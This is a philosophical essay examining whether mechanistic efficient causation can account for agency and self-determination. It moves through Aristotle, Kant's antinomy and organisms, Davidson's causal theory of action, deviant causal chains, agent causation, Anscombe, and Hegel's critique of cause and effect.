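# Can efficient causation alone ground agency? Self-determination, reciprocity and the limits of mechanistic models of action

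## What is being asked: causes, agents and self-determination

An agent does things, rather than merely having events occur in it, so a woman walking round a park is an agent and a stone rolling down the path beside her is not. An efficient cause brings about a change by acting on something, as one billiard ball moves another by striking it. A mechanistic model explains a thing wholly by its parts and the efficient causes acting on and among them. Philosophers have long disputed whether a world that such models describe completely could contain agents. Each event in that world follows from earlier events, which follow from still earlier ones, so it is hard to say at what point anybody does anything. The German philosophers Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel, who both took up this problem, tied agency to self-determination, meaning that an agent is the source of what it does, so that neither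 outside causes alone nor chance fixes its activity.

### One walk, four causes

Suppose the woman walks every morning for her health. Aristotle uses almost the same example in the second book of the *Physics*. When someone asks why a man is walking, people answer "to be healthy" and think they have named a cause. Aristotle counts four kinds of cause. The material cause is what a thing comes to be out of, as a statue comes to be out of bronze. The formal cause is what the thing is, such as the ratio 2:1 for the musical octave. The efficient cause is the source of the change, and his examples include a father and a man who gives advice. The final cause, or end, is that for the sake of which something happens. For the woman's walk, the material cause would be her legs and muscles, the formal cause would be whatever makes these movements walking rather than stumbling, the efficient cause might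 be a doctor's advice, and the final cause is health.

Aristotle regarded the four causes as compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* describes them as explanatory roles and illustrates them with the casting of a bronze statue. The caster makes a model, prepares a mould, then melts and pours the bronze. Each step makes sense only as a step towards the statue, and we can explain it that way without mentioning what the caster believes or wants. An explanation by ends therefore need not refer to anyone's mind, so Aristotle could also use one for the growth of teeth.

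An account that keeps only the efficient cause would say that the doctor's words reach the woman's ears, her brain changes, and the next morning nerves fire, muscles contract and her legs carry her out of the door. All of this may be true, and it may fully explain how her body came to move, but it leaves out that she walked for her health. By spring the walking has lowered her blood pressure and worn out her shoes, and nothing in the sequence of causes marks the first effect as the purpose of the walk and the second as a by-product. Nor can her later health have caused the earlier walking, since she would still have walked for her health even if she had died in February. Many philosophers today answer that the end was already among the efficient causes, in the form of her desire to be healthy and her belief that walking would help.

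Some of Aristotle's opponents wanted to explain nature without ends. They could say that rain falls because warm air rises and cools, and that if the corn grows as a result, the rain did not fall for the sake of the corn. Teeth, likewise, might grow sharp in front and broad behind by material necessity, and only by coincidence allow the animal to chew. Aristotle replied that coincidence cannot explain why teeth grow this way so regularly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is an argument to the best explanation and does not prove that there are ends in nature. It has also lost much of its force, since natural selection explains the regularity by the survival and reproduction of earlier animals with such teeth. The woman's walk is harder for the opponents to explain away, because hardly anyone doubts that she walks for a purpose.

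### Doing and happening

When a doctor taps a woman's knee, her leg kicks. Her own nerves and muscles produce the kick, but she does not perform it as an action, so a movement can be produced within a person's body without being something she does. Aristotle observes in the *Physics* that natural things, unlike beds and coats, have a source of motion and rest within themselves. But he counts earth, fire, air and water as natural things along with animals, and a rising flame does not act in the sense that a person does. An inner source of motion may be necessary for agency, but it is not sufficient.

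Self-determination can fail in two opposite ways. If a hypnotist makes the woman circle the park, something outside her determines what she does. Suppose instead that at a fork in the path a nerve cell in her brain fires at random and sends her left. Nobody controls her, but she is no more the source of the turn than she was of the kick. Removing outside control leaves only chance unless something further is involved, and it has proved very hard to say what that is.

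### Kant's Third Antinomy

Kant presented this difficulty as the third of four antinomies in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). An antinomy, in his usage, is a pair of opposed claims, each of which one can apparently prove by refuting the other. The thesis here is that causality by laws of nature is not the only causality, and that one must also assume a causality of freedom. The antithesis is that there is no freedom and everything happens by laws of nature.

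Kant argues for the thesis by supposing the opposite, that all causality follows laws of nature. Whatever happens then follows by a rule from an earlier state. That earlier state must itself have come about at some time, because if it had always existed, its effect would always have existed too. So it needs a cause, which needs an earlier cause, and the series of causes is never complete. But the law of nature is that nothing happens without a cause "sufficiently determined *a priori*", and an incomplete series cannot supply one. The supposition therefore contradicts itself, so some cause must begin a series spontaneously, with nothing earlier determining it to do so.

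For the antithesis, he supposes that such a spontaneous cause exists. If its act is truly a first beginning, the act follows the cause's earlier, inactive state without any causal connection to it, and this destroys the lawful order that makes experience coherent. Laws of freedom cannot replace the missing laws of nature, because a freedom that followed laws would only be nature under another name. An agent who escapes the laws of nature therefore escapes compulsion but also loses all guidance, so every free act would be like the random turn at the fork.

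The doubtful step in the proof of the thesis is its use of the word "sufficiently". In *The Freedom of Solar Systems*, Koschel reconstructs the proof as an argument against predeterminism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one moment fix everything that will ever happen. Sunshine melts a block of ice, but something external to the sunshine produced it, so the sunshine cannot be the cause that leaves no room for things to go otherwise. The same holds for the cause of the sunshine, and so on back. On this reading, Kant keeps the principle that every actual event follows necessarily from an earlier cause, and rejects only the idea that an infinite chain of such causes actually exists as a whole. A determinist can fairly answer that sunshine is enough to melt ice whatever made the sun shine. Kant gives the defender of the antithesis a related reply, that someone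 who admits no first moment in time has no need to look for a first cause either.

Kant argues that both sides can be right about different things. He distinguishes appearances, the objects of possible experience in space and time, from things as they are in themselves. If appearances were things in themselves, he thinks, nature would be the complete cause of every event and there would be no freedom. Since they are not, a person can have two characters. Her empirical character is the regular pattern of cause and effect in her conduct, and someone who knew all the appearances of her will could predict each of her actions with certainty. Her intelligible character grounds that pattern and is not in time, so no earlier event determines it. The same act then follows from earlier events and also, in a different relation, from her.

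Kant's example is a malicious lie. An investigator traces it to the liar's defective education, bad company, a temperament insensitive to shame, and the circumstances that prompted it. People accept this explanation but still blame the liar. They treat the lie as if he had begun an entirely new series of consequences by telling it, because they hold that reason could and should have determined him to act differently.

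Kant says he has shown only that freedom is not incompatible with nature, not that it is real or even possible. His account also places the source of the woman's walking outside time, where nobody can investigate it, and he says human reason cannot explain why a given intelligible character yields just this empirical one. Still, he rejected less demanding accounts of freedom. Koschel points to the passage in the later *Critique of Practical Reason* where Kant scorns the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns by itself once someone has wound it up. The immediate causes of the turnspit's movement lie inside it, but Kant did not think this is what anyone wants from freedom.

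### The tree and the watch

Nine years after the antinomy, Kant approached self-determination through living things. The *Critique of Judgement* (1790, also translated as *Critique of the Power of Judgment*) describes an organism as a natural end, something that is "cause and effect of itself". Section 64 explains the phrase with a tree. The tree produces another tree of the same species, which continues the species. It also produces itself as an individual, since it grows by turning foreign matter into material of its own kind. Finally, its parts depend on one another for survival. The tree produces the leaves, but the leaves also sustain the tree, which would die if it lost them repeatedly.

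In section 65, Kant compares the tree with a watch. Each part of a watch is also there for the sake of the others, and one wheel moves the next, but no wheel makes another. A watch does not replace missing parts, repair itself or produce other watches, and its parts and their form come from a watchmaker outside it. The parts of a tree produce one another and thereby the whole. Kant says that a machine has only motive force, while an organism also has formative force. The watch's purpose is external, because somebody else gave it, whereas the tree has an internal purpose through its own organisation. Kant makes this a principle in section 66, where he says that in an organised product of nature everything is an end and, reciprocally, also a means.

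Such a thing fits badly with efficient causation as Kant understood it. Efficient causes run in only one direction, so if one thing produces another, the second cannot have produced the first. With ends, dependence can run in both directions. In Kant's example, a house is the cause of the rent, but the thought of the rent was the cause of the house. Aristotle had noticed a similar loop, in which hard work causes fitness as its source of change, and fitness causes hard work as its end. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *design and autonomy*, describes the contrast as one of direction. In mechanical causation, the state of a system depends on the earlier state of its parts. In an organism, the whole seems to shape the parts, and people's only model for that is intelligent design, in which a conception of the whole comes first.

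In section 75 of the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant claims that people, given their cognitive powers, can judge how certain things are possible only by thinking of a cause that acts on intentions. He distinguishes this from the claim that those things could arise only from such a cause, on which he takes no position. He therefore does not conclude that somebody designed the tree.

Kant's reason, in section 77, lies in how human understanding works from parts to wholes, representing any real whole in nature as the joint effect of the forces of its parts. We can conceive without contradiction of a different understanding that would grasp the whole first, see the parts as following from it, and have no need of purposes. Human beings can make sense of a whole that determines its parts only by supposing that an *idea* of the whole was the cause, and Kant calls a product caused in this way a purpose.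 Talk of purpose in nature is thus a maxim of reflective judgement, which searches for a concept to bring order to the cases before it, rather than a finding of determining judgement about what the object is.

The restriction applies to claims both for and against mechanism. Kant is sure that mechanical causes alone will never enable any human being to understand how even a blade of grass is produced, but he refuses to say that it could not be produced mechanically. In the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, a later part of the same book, he calls it meritorious to pursue mechanical explanation of organisms as far as is plausible.

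Hegel rejected the restriction and took an organism's self-production to be a fact about the organism, not about the people who judge it. Ng (2017) reports in *From Actuality to Concept in Hegel's Logic* that Hegel calls the animal an end in itself because it produces itself by its own activity. He was also dissatisfied with the outcome of the antinomy. Ng describes him as wanting to demonstrate that freedom is actual, where Kant had at most secured room for its possibility. Hegel therefore claims more than Kant did, and it is fair to ask what justifies this. Koschel, who is sympathetic, warns that pointing to hearts, nourishment and healing will not persuade a determined sceptic, who will expect future research to explain these by external causes too.

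### Three questions in one

The question whether efficient causation alone can ground agency can mean at least three things:

- whether the world contains only efficient causes (a question of inventory);
- whether citing prior causes suffices to explain an action *as* an action, as something an agent did for the sake of something (a question of explanation);
- whether some arrangement of efficient causes suffices for there to be an agent (a question of constitution).

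People answer these questions differently. One philosopher may hold that there are only efficient causes and that they never add up to an agent, in which case there are no agents and the woman's walk is just something that happens. Another may agree that there are only efficient causes, hold that a living human being is an arrangement of them that amounts to an agent, and still deny that a list of prior causes explains her walk as a walk for health. The second philosopher's views are consistent. A game of chess needs no forces beyond those that move the players and the pieces, yet a complete record of those forces would not explain why a bishop move was good. A Cartesian dualist holds that the soul moves the body as an efficient cause and that its prior volition explains the act, but that no arrangement of anything could make a soul, because a soul has no parts.

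Kant's position shows why it helps to keep the questions apart. He holds that every event in nature has a prior cause, but he denies that such causes capture what people mean when they hold the liar responsible for the lie. He also thinks no arrangement of appearances, however intricate, could contain the absolute beginning that freedom requires.

The distinction also limits what any single argument can prove. A bare chain of causes does not single out health over worn-out shoes, but this is a point about explanation. Concluding that no arrangement of such causes could amount to an agent requires a further premise, and it is not obvious what that premise would be. Similarly, someone who found a prior cause for every movement of the woman's legs would not have explained why she walks or shown that she is not an agent.

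### Where Hegel puts causality

Hegel develops his own answer in the *Science of Logic*, published in three books between 1812 and 1816. It is more an examination of the basic concepts people use to think about anything than a study of valid inference, and Hegel orders these concepts so that the defects of each lead to the next. The Doctrine of Being deals with what things are taken on their own, in quality and quantity. The Doctrine of Essence deals with concepts that come in pairs, such as whole and parts, inner and outer, or cause and effect. The Doctrine of the Concept deals with purpose, life and the Concept itself (*Begriff*, in older translations "Notion"), which Hegel understands as a unity that determines its own differences and remains itself in them. Causality comes at the end of Essence, in a section called "Actuality", after substance and just before reciprocity, the relation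 in which each side is both cause and effect of the other. Ng reads that section as Hegel's move from necessity to freedom, which he makes through reciprocity. Hegel therefore does not dismiss cause and effect as an illusion, but he thinks the pair is adequate only for some things and fails for living and thinking ones.

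## Actions as events caused by beliefs and desires

The causal theory of action is a strong modern challenge to Hegel's view that cause and effect fail for thinking things. On this theory, an event is an action if the agent's own mental states cause it in the right way. The theory builds on the reply that the purpose of the woman's walk was already among its efficient causes, in her desire for health and her belief about walking. On this view, the movement of her legs is her action because that desire and belief caused it in the right way.

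The theory can explain why health was the purpose of the walk and wearing out her shoes was not: her desire and belief were directed at health, and she had no such attitude towards wearing out her shoes. Her desire also came before the walk, so it could cause it even if she died in February.

### One act, two reasons

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the 1963 article that gave the theory its modern form. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that when the article appeared, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They thought that if Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, the decision made sense of the kneeling but did not cause it.

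Davidson agreed that a reason makes sense of an action. What he called the primary reason consists of a "pro attitude", which is any desire, value, sense of duty or passing urge that favours actions of a certain kind, and the belief that this action is of that kind. The primary reason explains an action only under a description. For example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are three descriptions of one action, but his wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler.

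The argument for causation starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose someone poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner knows that the act serves both desires, and either one would make sense of it. If he acted only out of mercy, something must make this true, and it cannot be the fit between desire and act, because the other desire fits just as well. Davidson proposes that the merciful desire caused the poisoning and the selfish one did not. He adds that the poisoner may be mistaken about which desire moved him, so the poisoner's own account does not settle the question either.

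Davidson argues for the causal view by inference to the best explanation, recommending it "failing a satisfactory alternative". *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that this inference is weaker than it looks. To explain why one desire rather than another caused the action, causalists have to say that it was the stronger motive, and opponents of the causal theory can appeal to strength too. Those opponents would then need to say what strength is, if it is not a tendency to bring about action, and it is hard to see how they could do so without appealing to causes.

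Davidson also answered the objection that desires cannot cause actions because causes require laws, and no law connects wanting to be healthy with going for walks. He replied that some law must cover a cause and its effect, but it may describe them in different terms from ours. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody looks for a law about events reported on those pages. Likewise, the laws that cover a desire and an action may be neurological or chemical.

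Another critic, A. I. Melden, feared that an agent whose desires caused her conduct would be a helpless victim of what went on inside her. Davidson thought this assumed that every cause needs someone to operate it. On that assumption, either the agent operates the causes of her own action, which starts a regress, or somebody else does, which makes her a victim. Davidson replied that some causes have no operator, including the states of a person that are also her reasons.

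### The climber

The theory can now be set out as conditions. A person does something intentionally, under a given description, if and only if:

1. she has a pro attitude towards actions with a certain property;
2. she believes that what she does, under that description, has the property;
3. this attitude and belief cause what she does;
4. they cause it in the right way.

Davidson added the fourth condition because of a case he published in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber has the attitude and the belief, and together they cause the movement they give him reason to make. Yet he does not choose to let go or do so intentionally. The first three conditions hold, so the fourth must be the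 one that fails.

Davidson saw that the difficulty remains even if the want and belief must first cause a further want, to loosen his hold at this moment, because that further want might unnerve him too. According to Brewer, the problem is that the climber's want and belief cause him to let go, but their being reasons *for* letting go makes no causal difference. They frighten him into letting go, and a sudden noise might have had the same effect.

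Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which the right mental states cause the right movement, but in a way that keeps it from being an action. Deviance can also occur later in the chain, between the movement and its intended result. In a case that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample and kill the victim. The gunman did act, since he fired intentionally, but he did not intentionally kill in this way. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Geert Keil follows John Bishop in calling the climber's case basic deviance and the gunman's non-basic. Basic deviance matters more here because it concerns whether there is any action at all.

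### Attempts to say what the right way is

Science cannot determine on its own which causal chains are deviant. Alvin Goldman thought it unfair to expect philosophers to supply the neurophysiology of normal action, but physiologists could look for what the deviant cases have in common only after somebody had told them which cases were deviant. A chain that runs through an attack of nerves obeys the laws of nature as well as any other. Keil compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its other effects only in being unwanted, not in any physical property.

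Myles Brand tried to exclude cases like the climber's, where nervousness comes between the intention and the movement. He required the mental cause to produce the start of the bodily process *proximately*, with no event in between. This requirement uses only efficient causes, and it excludes the climber. Keil objects that it also excludes many ordinary actions, in which something does come between the mental cause and the movement. Bishop doubts that the idea of a proximate cause makes any more sense than the idea of two neighbouring points on a line. It is also unclear whether immediacy is what matters, since the climber would be no more of an agent if panic followed instantly on his intention.

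Bishop, like Christopher Peacocke before him, asks instead whether the movement is sensitive to what the agent intends to do. If the agent had intended something slightly different, her movement should have differed to match. If the climber had intended to lower his companion gently, or to wait until he reached a ledge, his nerves would still have loosened his grip, so the letting go does not depend on the content of the intention in the way an action does.

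Keil thinks a theory like Davidson's cannot use sensitivity, because Davidson's causal relation holds between two events however they are described, while sensitivity depends on the intention's content. This is a fair objection to Davidson's version, but it does not show that sensitivity needs more than efficient causes. A boiler's heat output, for example, depends on its thermostat setting, and every step between the two is a push or a current. The harder problem is that sensitivity is not enough for action. Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions and, each time, decides to stimulate the nerves that will produce the matching movement. The movements match the intentions closely, but they seem to be the neurophysiologist's doing. Bishop therefore adds the condition that if somebody monitors and corrects the process, the feedback signals must return to the agent's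 own mind and not to another person's. This condition refers to the agent only to specify whose mental processes the signals must reach.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent is guiding it while it happens, whatever events came before. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, yet he is guiding the car because he is ready to step in. Frankfurt also thought that a spider guides its legs as it walks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly places the spider's goal-directed activity between involuntary behaviour and intentional action. Frankfurt's account correctly implies that the climber's slip is not an action, because he is not guiding his fingers, but Frankfurt offered it as an alternative to the causal theory. A causalist cannot simply adopt the notion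 of guidance, because guidance already seems to be something an agent does.

Alfred Mele and Joshua Shepherd have tried to explain guidance causally. For Mele, an intention sets off a movement and then continues to sustain and direct it. He describes agents whose motor system shuts down whenever something alien interferes with this process. If a climber of this kind dropped his companion because he was unnerved, the drop would not be an action. Mele leaves open whether human beings are built like that. For Shepherd, an agent has control over some behaviour to the extent that she can repeatedly bring it into line with her plan across a suitable range of circumstances, and an action is the exercise of this capacity. A climber who lets go on purpose can try again if the rope catches on his glove, whereas a nervous spasm does not adjust in this way.

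This is the most promising of the repairs, and efficient causes can certainly produce feedback and correction. But correction requires a standard, which here comes from the content of the plan. The same hand movement is a success if the plan was to drop the companion and an error if it was to hold him. Causal theorists take this content for granted when they begin with beliefs and desires. None of these repairs addresses whether efficient causes can also explain how a state comes to have content, and so to set a standard.

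Davidson himself gave up hope of spelling out the right way, because a complete statement of the conditions would be a strict law connecting states of mind with actions, and he thought there could be no such laws. Keil defends this "defeatism" for a different reason, which applies best to cases like the wild pigs. A plan leaves out most of the details of the events that fulfil it, and no rule fixes in advance which unexpected details will matter. He compares a plan to a novel, which may leave open whether the heroine has a mole on her shoulder.

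Davidson can give up on a definition and keep the theory, because he described his reduction as "not definitional but ontological". On this view, an action involves desires, beliefs, bodily movements and causal relations among them, and no special acts of will. This may be true even if nobody can define those causal relations in other terms. Still, someone who asks whether an arrangement of efficient causes is enough for agency wants to know which arrangement, and learns very little from the answer "the right one".

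### The missing agent

David Velleman raised a different difficulty in 1992. He argued that even when nothing goes astray, the causal theory describes desires and beliefs causing an intention, and the intention causing a movement, all within a person who takes no part in it. In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, but their voices rise and they part in anger. The man later realises that accumulated grievances had led him to decide to end the friendship, and that this decision had made his remarks sharper. His desires caused the decision and the decision caused his behaviour, perhaps without any accident like the climber's. Yet he may well feel that his resentment was speaking and he was not. Velleman's problem, as Jennifer Hornsby quotes it in *Agency and Alienation*, is that of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

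Velleman's own answer is still causal. When we say that a person digests her dinner, we do not deny that her stomach does the digesting. Similarly, a person may act because something in her performs the agent's role, which is to weigh her motives against one another and add its own force to the one that prevails. For Velleman, that something is a desire to act in accordance with reasons. The man could disown his resentment by standing back and asking whether it gave him good reason to act, but he could not disown the desire to act on reasons this way, because asking for a reason to be moved by it would already exercise that desire. Velleman (2014) later argues that action as such has a built-in aim, and that acting for a reason depends on that aim.

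Velleman thus finds an efficient cause that is hard to regard as an alien force. But his argument shows only that nobody can examine this desire critically without being moved by it. This makes the desire unavoidable for anyone who reflects, though it may still not be the person. A critic may also ask why the man counts as acting when this desire moves him if he was only an onlooker when resentment moved him. Velleman has to reply that being an agent is nothing more than having a part that plays this role.

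Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, thinks adding another mental state could not help, because the theory treats agency as something to be found among events. In one of her examples, a woman decides not to take a chocolate and keeps her hand still. In another, a woman lets the telephone ring because she does not want to be disturbed. Both do something intentionally, and their beliefs and desires explain it, but neither makes a bodily movement for those beliefs and desires to cause. A third woman spoils a show to take revenge on the producer. She might do this by slipping a sleeping tablet into the leading performer's drink or by not turning up, but either way her desire for revenge explains why she spoiled it. Hornsby concludes that such explanations are about why a person did what she did, not why some event occurred.

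Cases of refraining count against the theory as a general account of agency. Davidson said in a 1963 footnote that he counted intentional omissions as actions, so his theory was meant to explain them. A causalist can widen the account by letting desires explain why a movement did *not* occur, but must then give up the simple picture of one event causing another. Hornsby's conclusion about explanation is harder to turn into one about what agents are. She does not deny that action explanations are causal, or that actions are events. An explanation may mention the whole person even when processes inside the person make it true, as with digestion, and Hornsby needs to show that acting is different in this respect. She argues elsewhere that states of mind may help explain why someone's body moved, but that the person's own part in bringing about the result has to be introduced separately.

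### The agent as a cause

Some philosophers respond to the worry that the agent goes missing when only events are causes by making the agent a cause. *Agents and Their Actions* describes the deepest division on this subject as between philosophers who think causal relations between events are enough for genuine agency and "agent causalists", who deny it. Roderick Chisholm revived the agent-causal view in the 1960s, using Aristotle's example of a man who moves his hand, which moves a staff, which moves a stone. According to Chisholm, events in the man's brain cause his hand to move, but the man himself causes at least one of those events, and nothing causes him to do so. Timothy O'Connor, in *Agent causation*, treats causation by agents and causation by events as two species of one basic idea, causal production. Helen Steward extends the view to many other animals, which she thinks settle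 by their movements what earlier events left open.

Agent causation is still efficient causation as Aristotle understood it, since his examples of efficient causes include a father and an adviser, which are things and not events. Agent causalists keep the idea that a cause produces a change, but disagree with Davidson about what can be a cause. They must also explain how an agent's causing a movement fits with the physical causes of the same movement.

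C. D. Broad had already stated the best-known objection in a 1934 lecture. Suppose the woman sets out on her walk at seven. If the whole cause is the woman herself, who was there at six and will be there at eight, nothing in the cause explains why she set out at seven. If we add that she noticed the clock at seven, her noticing it is an event, and that event now seems to be the cause.

O'Connor replies that causation by agents is compatible with ordinary explanations by reasons. The woman had a reason to leave at seven and knew that it was seven. On his view this explains why she set out then, although she, and not the reason, caused her to leave. This works when the reason favours a particular moment, but often it does not, and the agent might just as well have acted a minute later. Defenders can answer that causation by events sometimes leaves the same gap, since the state of a radioactive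 atom does not explain why it decays at one moment and not another. This comparison makes the gap easier to accept, but it also brings back the problem of the random turn at the fork.

A bolder reply, which Steward is sympathetic to, is that things in general are causes. A stone breaks a window by hitting it, and "the hitting broke the window" is just a shorter way of saying so. The effect happens when it does because that is when the thing exercises its power, so Broad's demand is no harder to meet for people than for stones. But because the reply treats people and stones alike, it does not explain what makes the woman an agent and the stone not one. The difference must lie in *how* she causes her movements, and her purposes are the obvious candidate.

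### Means and ends as the form of an action

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), published six years before Davidson's article, starts from purposes. Her central example is a man who pumps drinking water into a house, knowing that someone has poisoned the source. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he answers that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the house's tank, and he is filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of what he is already doing, and each narrower description specifies how he is doing it. He is also casting a shadow on the rocks and making the pump click, but he does these things for no purpose, so those descriptions do not belong to the series.

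For Anscombe, this order of means and ends is what makes the pumping intentional. She denies that some further event, before or during a movement, makes it an action. An inner thought could not do this, because the man's telling himself as he pumps that he is only earning his wages does not make it true. He normally knows what he is doing without having to observe it, and this knowledge is part of what gives the events their order. In Aristotle's terms, her explanation relies on formal and final causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a wave of similar recent work that derives the forms of practical reasoning from the structure of action rather than from the interplay of beliefs and desires.

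The climber presents no special difficulty for her. If someone asks why he is letting go, he can say only that the thought unnerved him, which gives a cause but not a purpose. His loosening grip is not a step in anything he is doing, so she does not need to specify the right kind of causal route.

Causalists reply with the argument from two reasons. Davidson accepted that we explain an action by placing it in a larger pattern, but he pointed out that cause and effect also form a pattern, and he asked what other pattern his opponents had in mind. He took up Melden's example of a driver who raises his arm near a turning. The driver may know that he ought to signal and how to do it, Davidson says, and still not have raised his arm for that reason. The man at the pump may likewise hate the people in the house and need his wages. Both series of means and ends fit his movements, but he may be pumping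 for the sake of only one. Anscombe's defenders can say that the difference would show in what he did if his pay stopped or the water turned out to be harmless. The causalist will then ask what fact about him now makes it true that he would stop in one case and carry on in the other. A natural answer is that one of the desires is causing him to pump.

Davidson's later work on intention raises a further difficulty for the view that intention is the form of an action. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never start. Her intention cannot be the form of her action, since there is no action, so it seems to be a separate state of mind. If there are such states, it would be odd if they vanished as soon as people began to act. A person who has written the first letter of the word "action" seems to have the same attitude towards the remaining letters as she had towards the whole word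 a moment earlier. Anscombe's followers can answer that intending is already the earliest stage of doing something, and that some doings get no further, but this greatly broadens what counts as doing something.

None of these replies shows that the order of means and ends is only a sequence of causes. A causalist can agree with Anscombe that an action has this order and maintain that the agent's beliefs and desires produce it. But the climber's desire also produced a movement that served it, so the beliefs and desires must produce the action as the agent's way of getting what she wants. The causalist still has to explain this condition without using the idea of doing one thing for the sake of another.

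## Hegel on why cause and effect cannot explain living and thinking things

Defenders and critics of the causal theory of action argue about which causes make a movement an action. In the *Science of Logic*, Hegel asks the more basic question of what it means to call anything a cause, and he concludes that the relation of cause and effect does not properly apply to living or thinking things. In a few dense pages headed "The Relation of Causality", he begins with formal causality, which is the bare idea of a cause, and moves on to finite causality, which concerns particular things such as rain and stones.

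### Rain and wetness

Hegel arrives at causality from substance, the lasting thing that shows itself in changing states. A substance is a cause when it produces an effect that it distinguishes from itself. But it is a cause only while it acts, and once the cause has gone, what remains is just a state of affairs, no longer an effect. Hegel infers that cause and effect have the same content and differ only in form, with that content appearing once as what produces and once as what is produced.

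The inference is weak as it stands. Nobody is a parent without having a child, yet parents and children differ in many ways. Hegel's claim is easier to accept if he is still thinking of one substance and its own states, which is how McTaggart (1910) reads the passage in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*. On his reading, formal causality relates an axe to its own properties, while ordinary causality relates the axe to a tree. He objects that Hegel extends the identity of content from the first relation to the second without showing that it still holds there.

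Hegel holds that ordinary causes have the same content as their effects, and he gives four examples. Rain causes wetness, but the wetness is the same water that fell as rain. A pigment gives a surface its colour, and the colour on the surface is that pigment. A moving body strikes another and passes on exactly as much motion as it loses. A person's inner disposition causes a deed, and the two have the same content and worth. Hegel thinks that explaining an effect by such a cause is saying the same thing twice. The cause's other properties play no part in producing the effect. A painter has many qualities that do not enter into the painting, and a stone's colour makes no difference to the push it gives.

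McTaggart replies that rain alone does not make a roof wet. The wind had to drive the clouds over the house and a builder had to put the roof there, yet neither the wind nor the builder is part of the wetness. Rain also falls in separate drops, while the wetness may be an even film, and two things can consist of the same matter without being identical. Hegel claims that an effect is identical only with its immediate cause, but if A is identical with B, and B with C, then A should be identical with C, however remote a cause it is.

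Hegel's collision example is his strongest, because the momentum one body loses does pass to the other. But many causes transfer nothing like this to their effects. If someone kicks away a ladder with a man on it, the energy of his fall comes almost entirely from his height above the ground rather than from the kick.

Lyssy (2020), in *Kausalität und Objektivität bei Hegel*, defends Hegel by arguing that he chose bad explanations on purpose. Newton's optics had already discredited the idea that a pigment simply transfers its colour, and Hegel knew this. According to Lyssy, the examples show that a sentence of the form "x causes y" can be true and still explain nothing, so anyone who wants real explanations also needs criteria for which features of a situation are relevant. This is a sensible lesson, but Hegel does not seem to have meant the rain example as a bad one. He repeats it in his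 shorter treatment, *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences*, where he says that we can see the identity of cause and effect even in finite causes.

A better defence is to turn the claim into one about explanation. A cause explains the features it passes on to its effect, and something else must explain any others. The kick explains why the man fell when he did, while his height and gravity explain how hard he landed. This weaker claim is plausible and, unlike Hegel's own version, allows that a cause can contribute very little to the character of its effect.

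The example of the disposition and the deed bears directly on the causal theory of action. Lyssy calls it circular to explain wicked deeds by a wicked disposition, because we infer the disposition from the deeds. That is a fair criticism of some explanations of conduct, but not of Davidson's. We might have known about both desires of the man who poisoned Charles before he acted, so saying that he acted out of mercy is informative.

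### The stone and the endless series

A moving stone is a cause because it can break a window. But its motion is only one of its features, alongside its colour and shape, and it got that motion from something else. Hegel makes the same point about rain, which falls only after some force has lifted the water into the air and gathered it into a heavy enough mass. A finite cause thus gets its power to act from another cause, which gets its power from yet another, and so on without end. The series of effects is also endless, since the broken window has effects of its own.

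Hegel explains why the series never stops. In the *Encyclopedia*, he says that a finite cause is also an effect, but in a different relation. The stone is an effect in relation to the hand that threw it and a cause in relation to the window. It is not the source of its own activity in either relation, so we have to look for the source in the thing before it, where the same problem arises. Hegel calls a series that only ever adds another member of the same kind a "spurious infinity".

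McTaggart sees no contradiction in an infinite series of causes. The series would be contradictory if each thing had its nature only in its cause, because then nothing would have a nature. But a stone has its own weight and hardness, whatever caused them, and an infinite series of causes merely means that the stone stands in infinitely many relations. McTaggart accepts that a mind taking the causes one at a time would never finish explaining the stone, but he does not think this makes the series impossible. He also notes that Hegel never calls the series contradictory and does not base the next step of the *Logic* on it.

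So the regress may be merely long, and Hegel's defenders should agree that every event in the series has a good cause. They should object that each thing in the series only passes on what it has received, so nothing in it is self-determining. A first cause, which the thesis of Kant's antinomy demands, would start the series, but the stone would still get its motion from outside.

On this reading, the argument shows that if everything were related to its causes as the stone is, nothing would determine itself. Someone who believes only in efficient causes can accept this and deny that everything is like the stone. The woman who walks for her health also has an endless series of causes behind her, including her parents and her doctor. But unlike the stone, she notices when she has taken a wrong turning and corrects it. The regress applies equally to both, so we cannot use it to decide whether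 this difference makes her the source of her walk.

### Food, fever and Homer

In his discussion of finite causality, Hegel calls it "inadmissible" to say that food causes blood, that chill and damp cause fever, that the Ionian climate caused Homer's works, or that Caesar's ambition caused the fall of the Roman republic. In each case, the supposed cause has a different content from the effect. Hegel's reason is that a living thing changes whatever acts on it, and so "does not let the cause come to its effect". The body, for example, breaks food down and makes something of its own from it. Hegel thinks mind does this to a still higher degree, because it interrupts the causes that reach it and turns them into something else.

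Hegel concludes that historians who enjoy tracing great events to trivial incidents identify at most the occasion of those events. He says that such an event did not need that particular stimulus, and that countless others could have prompted it.

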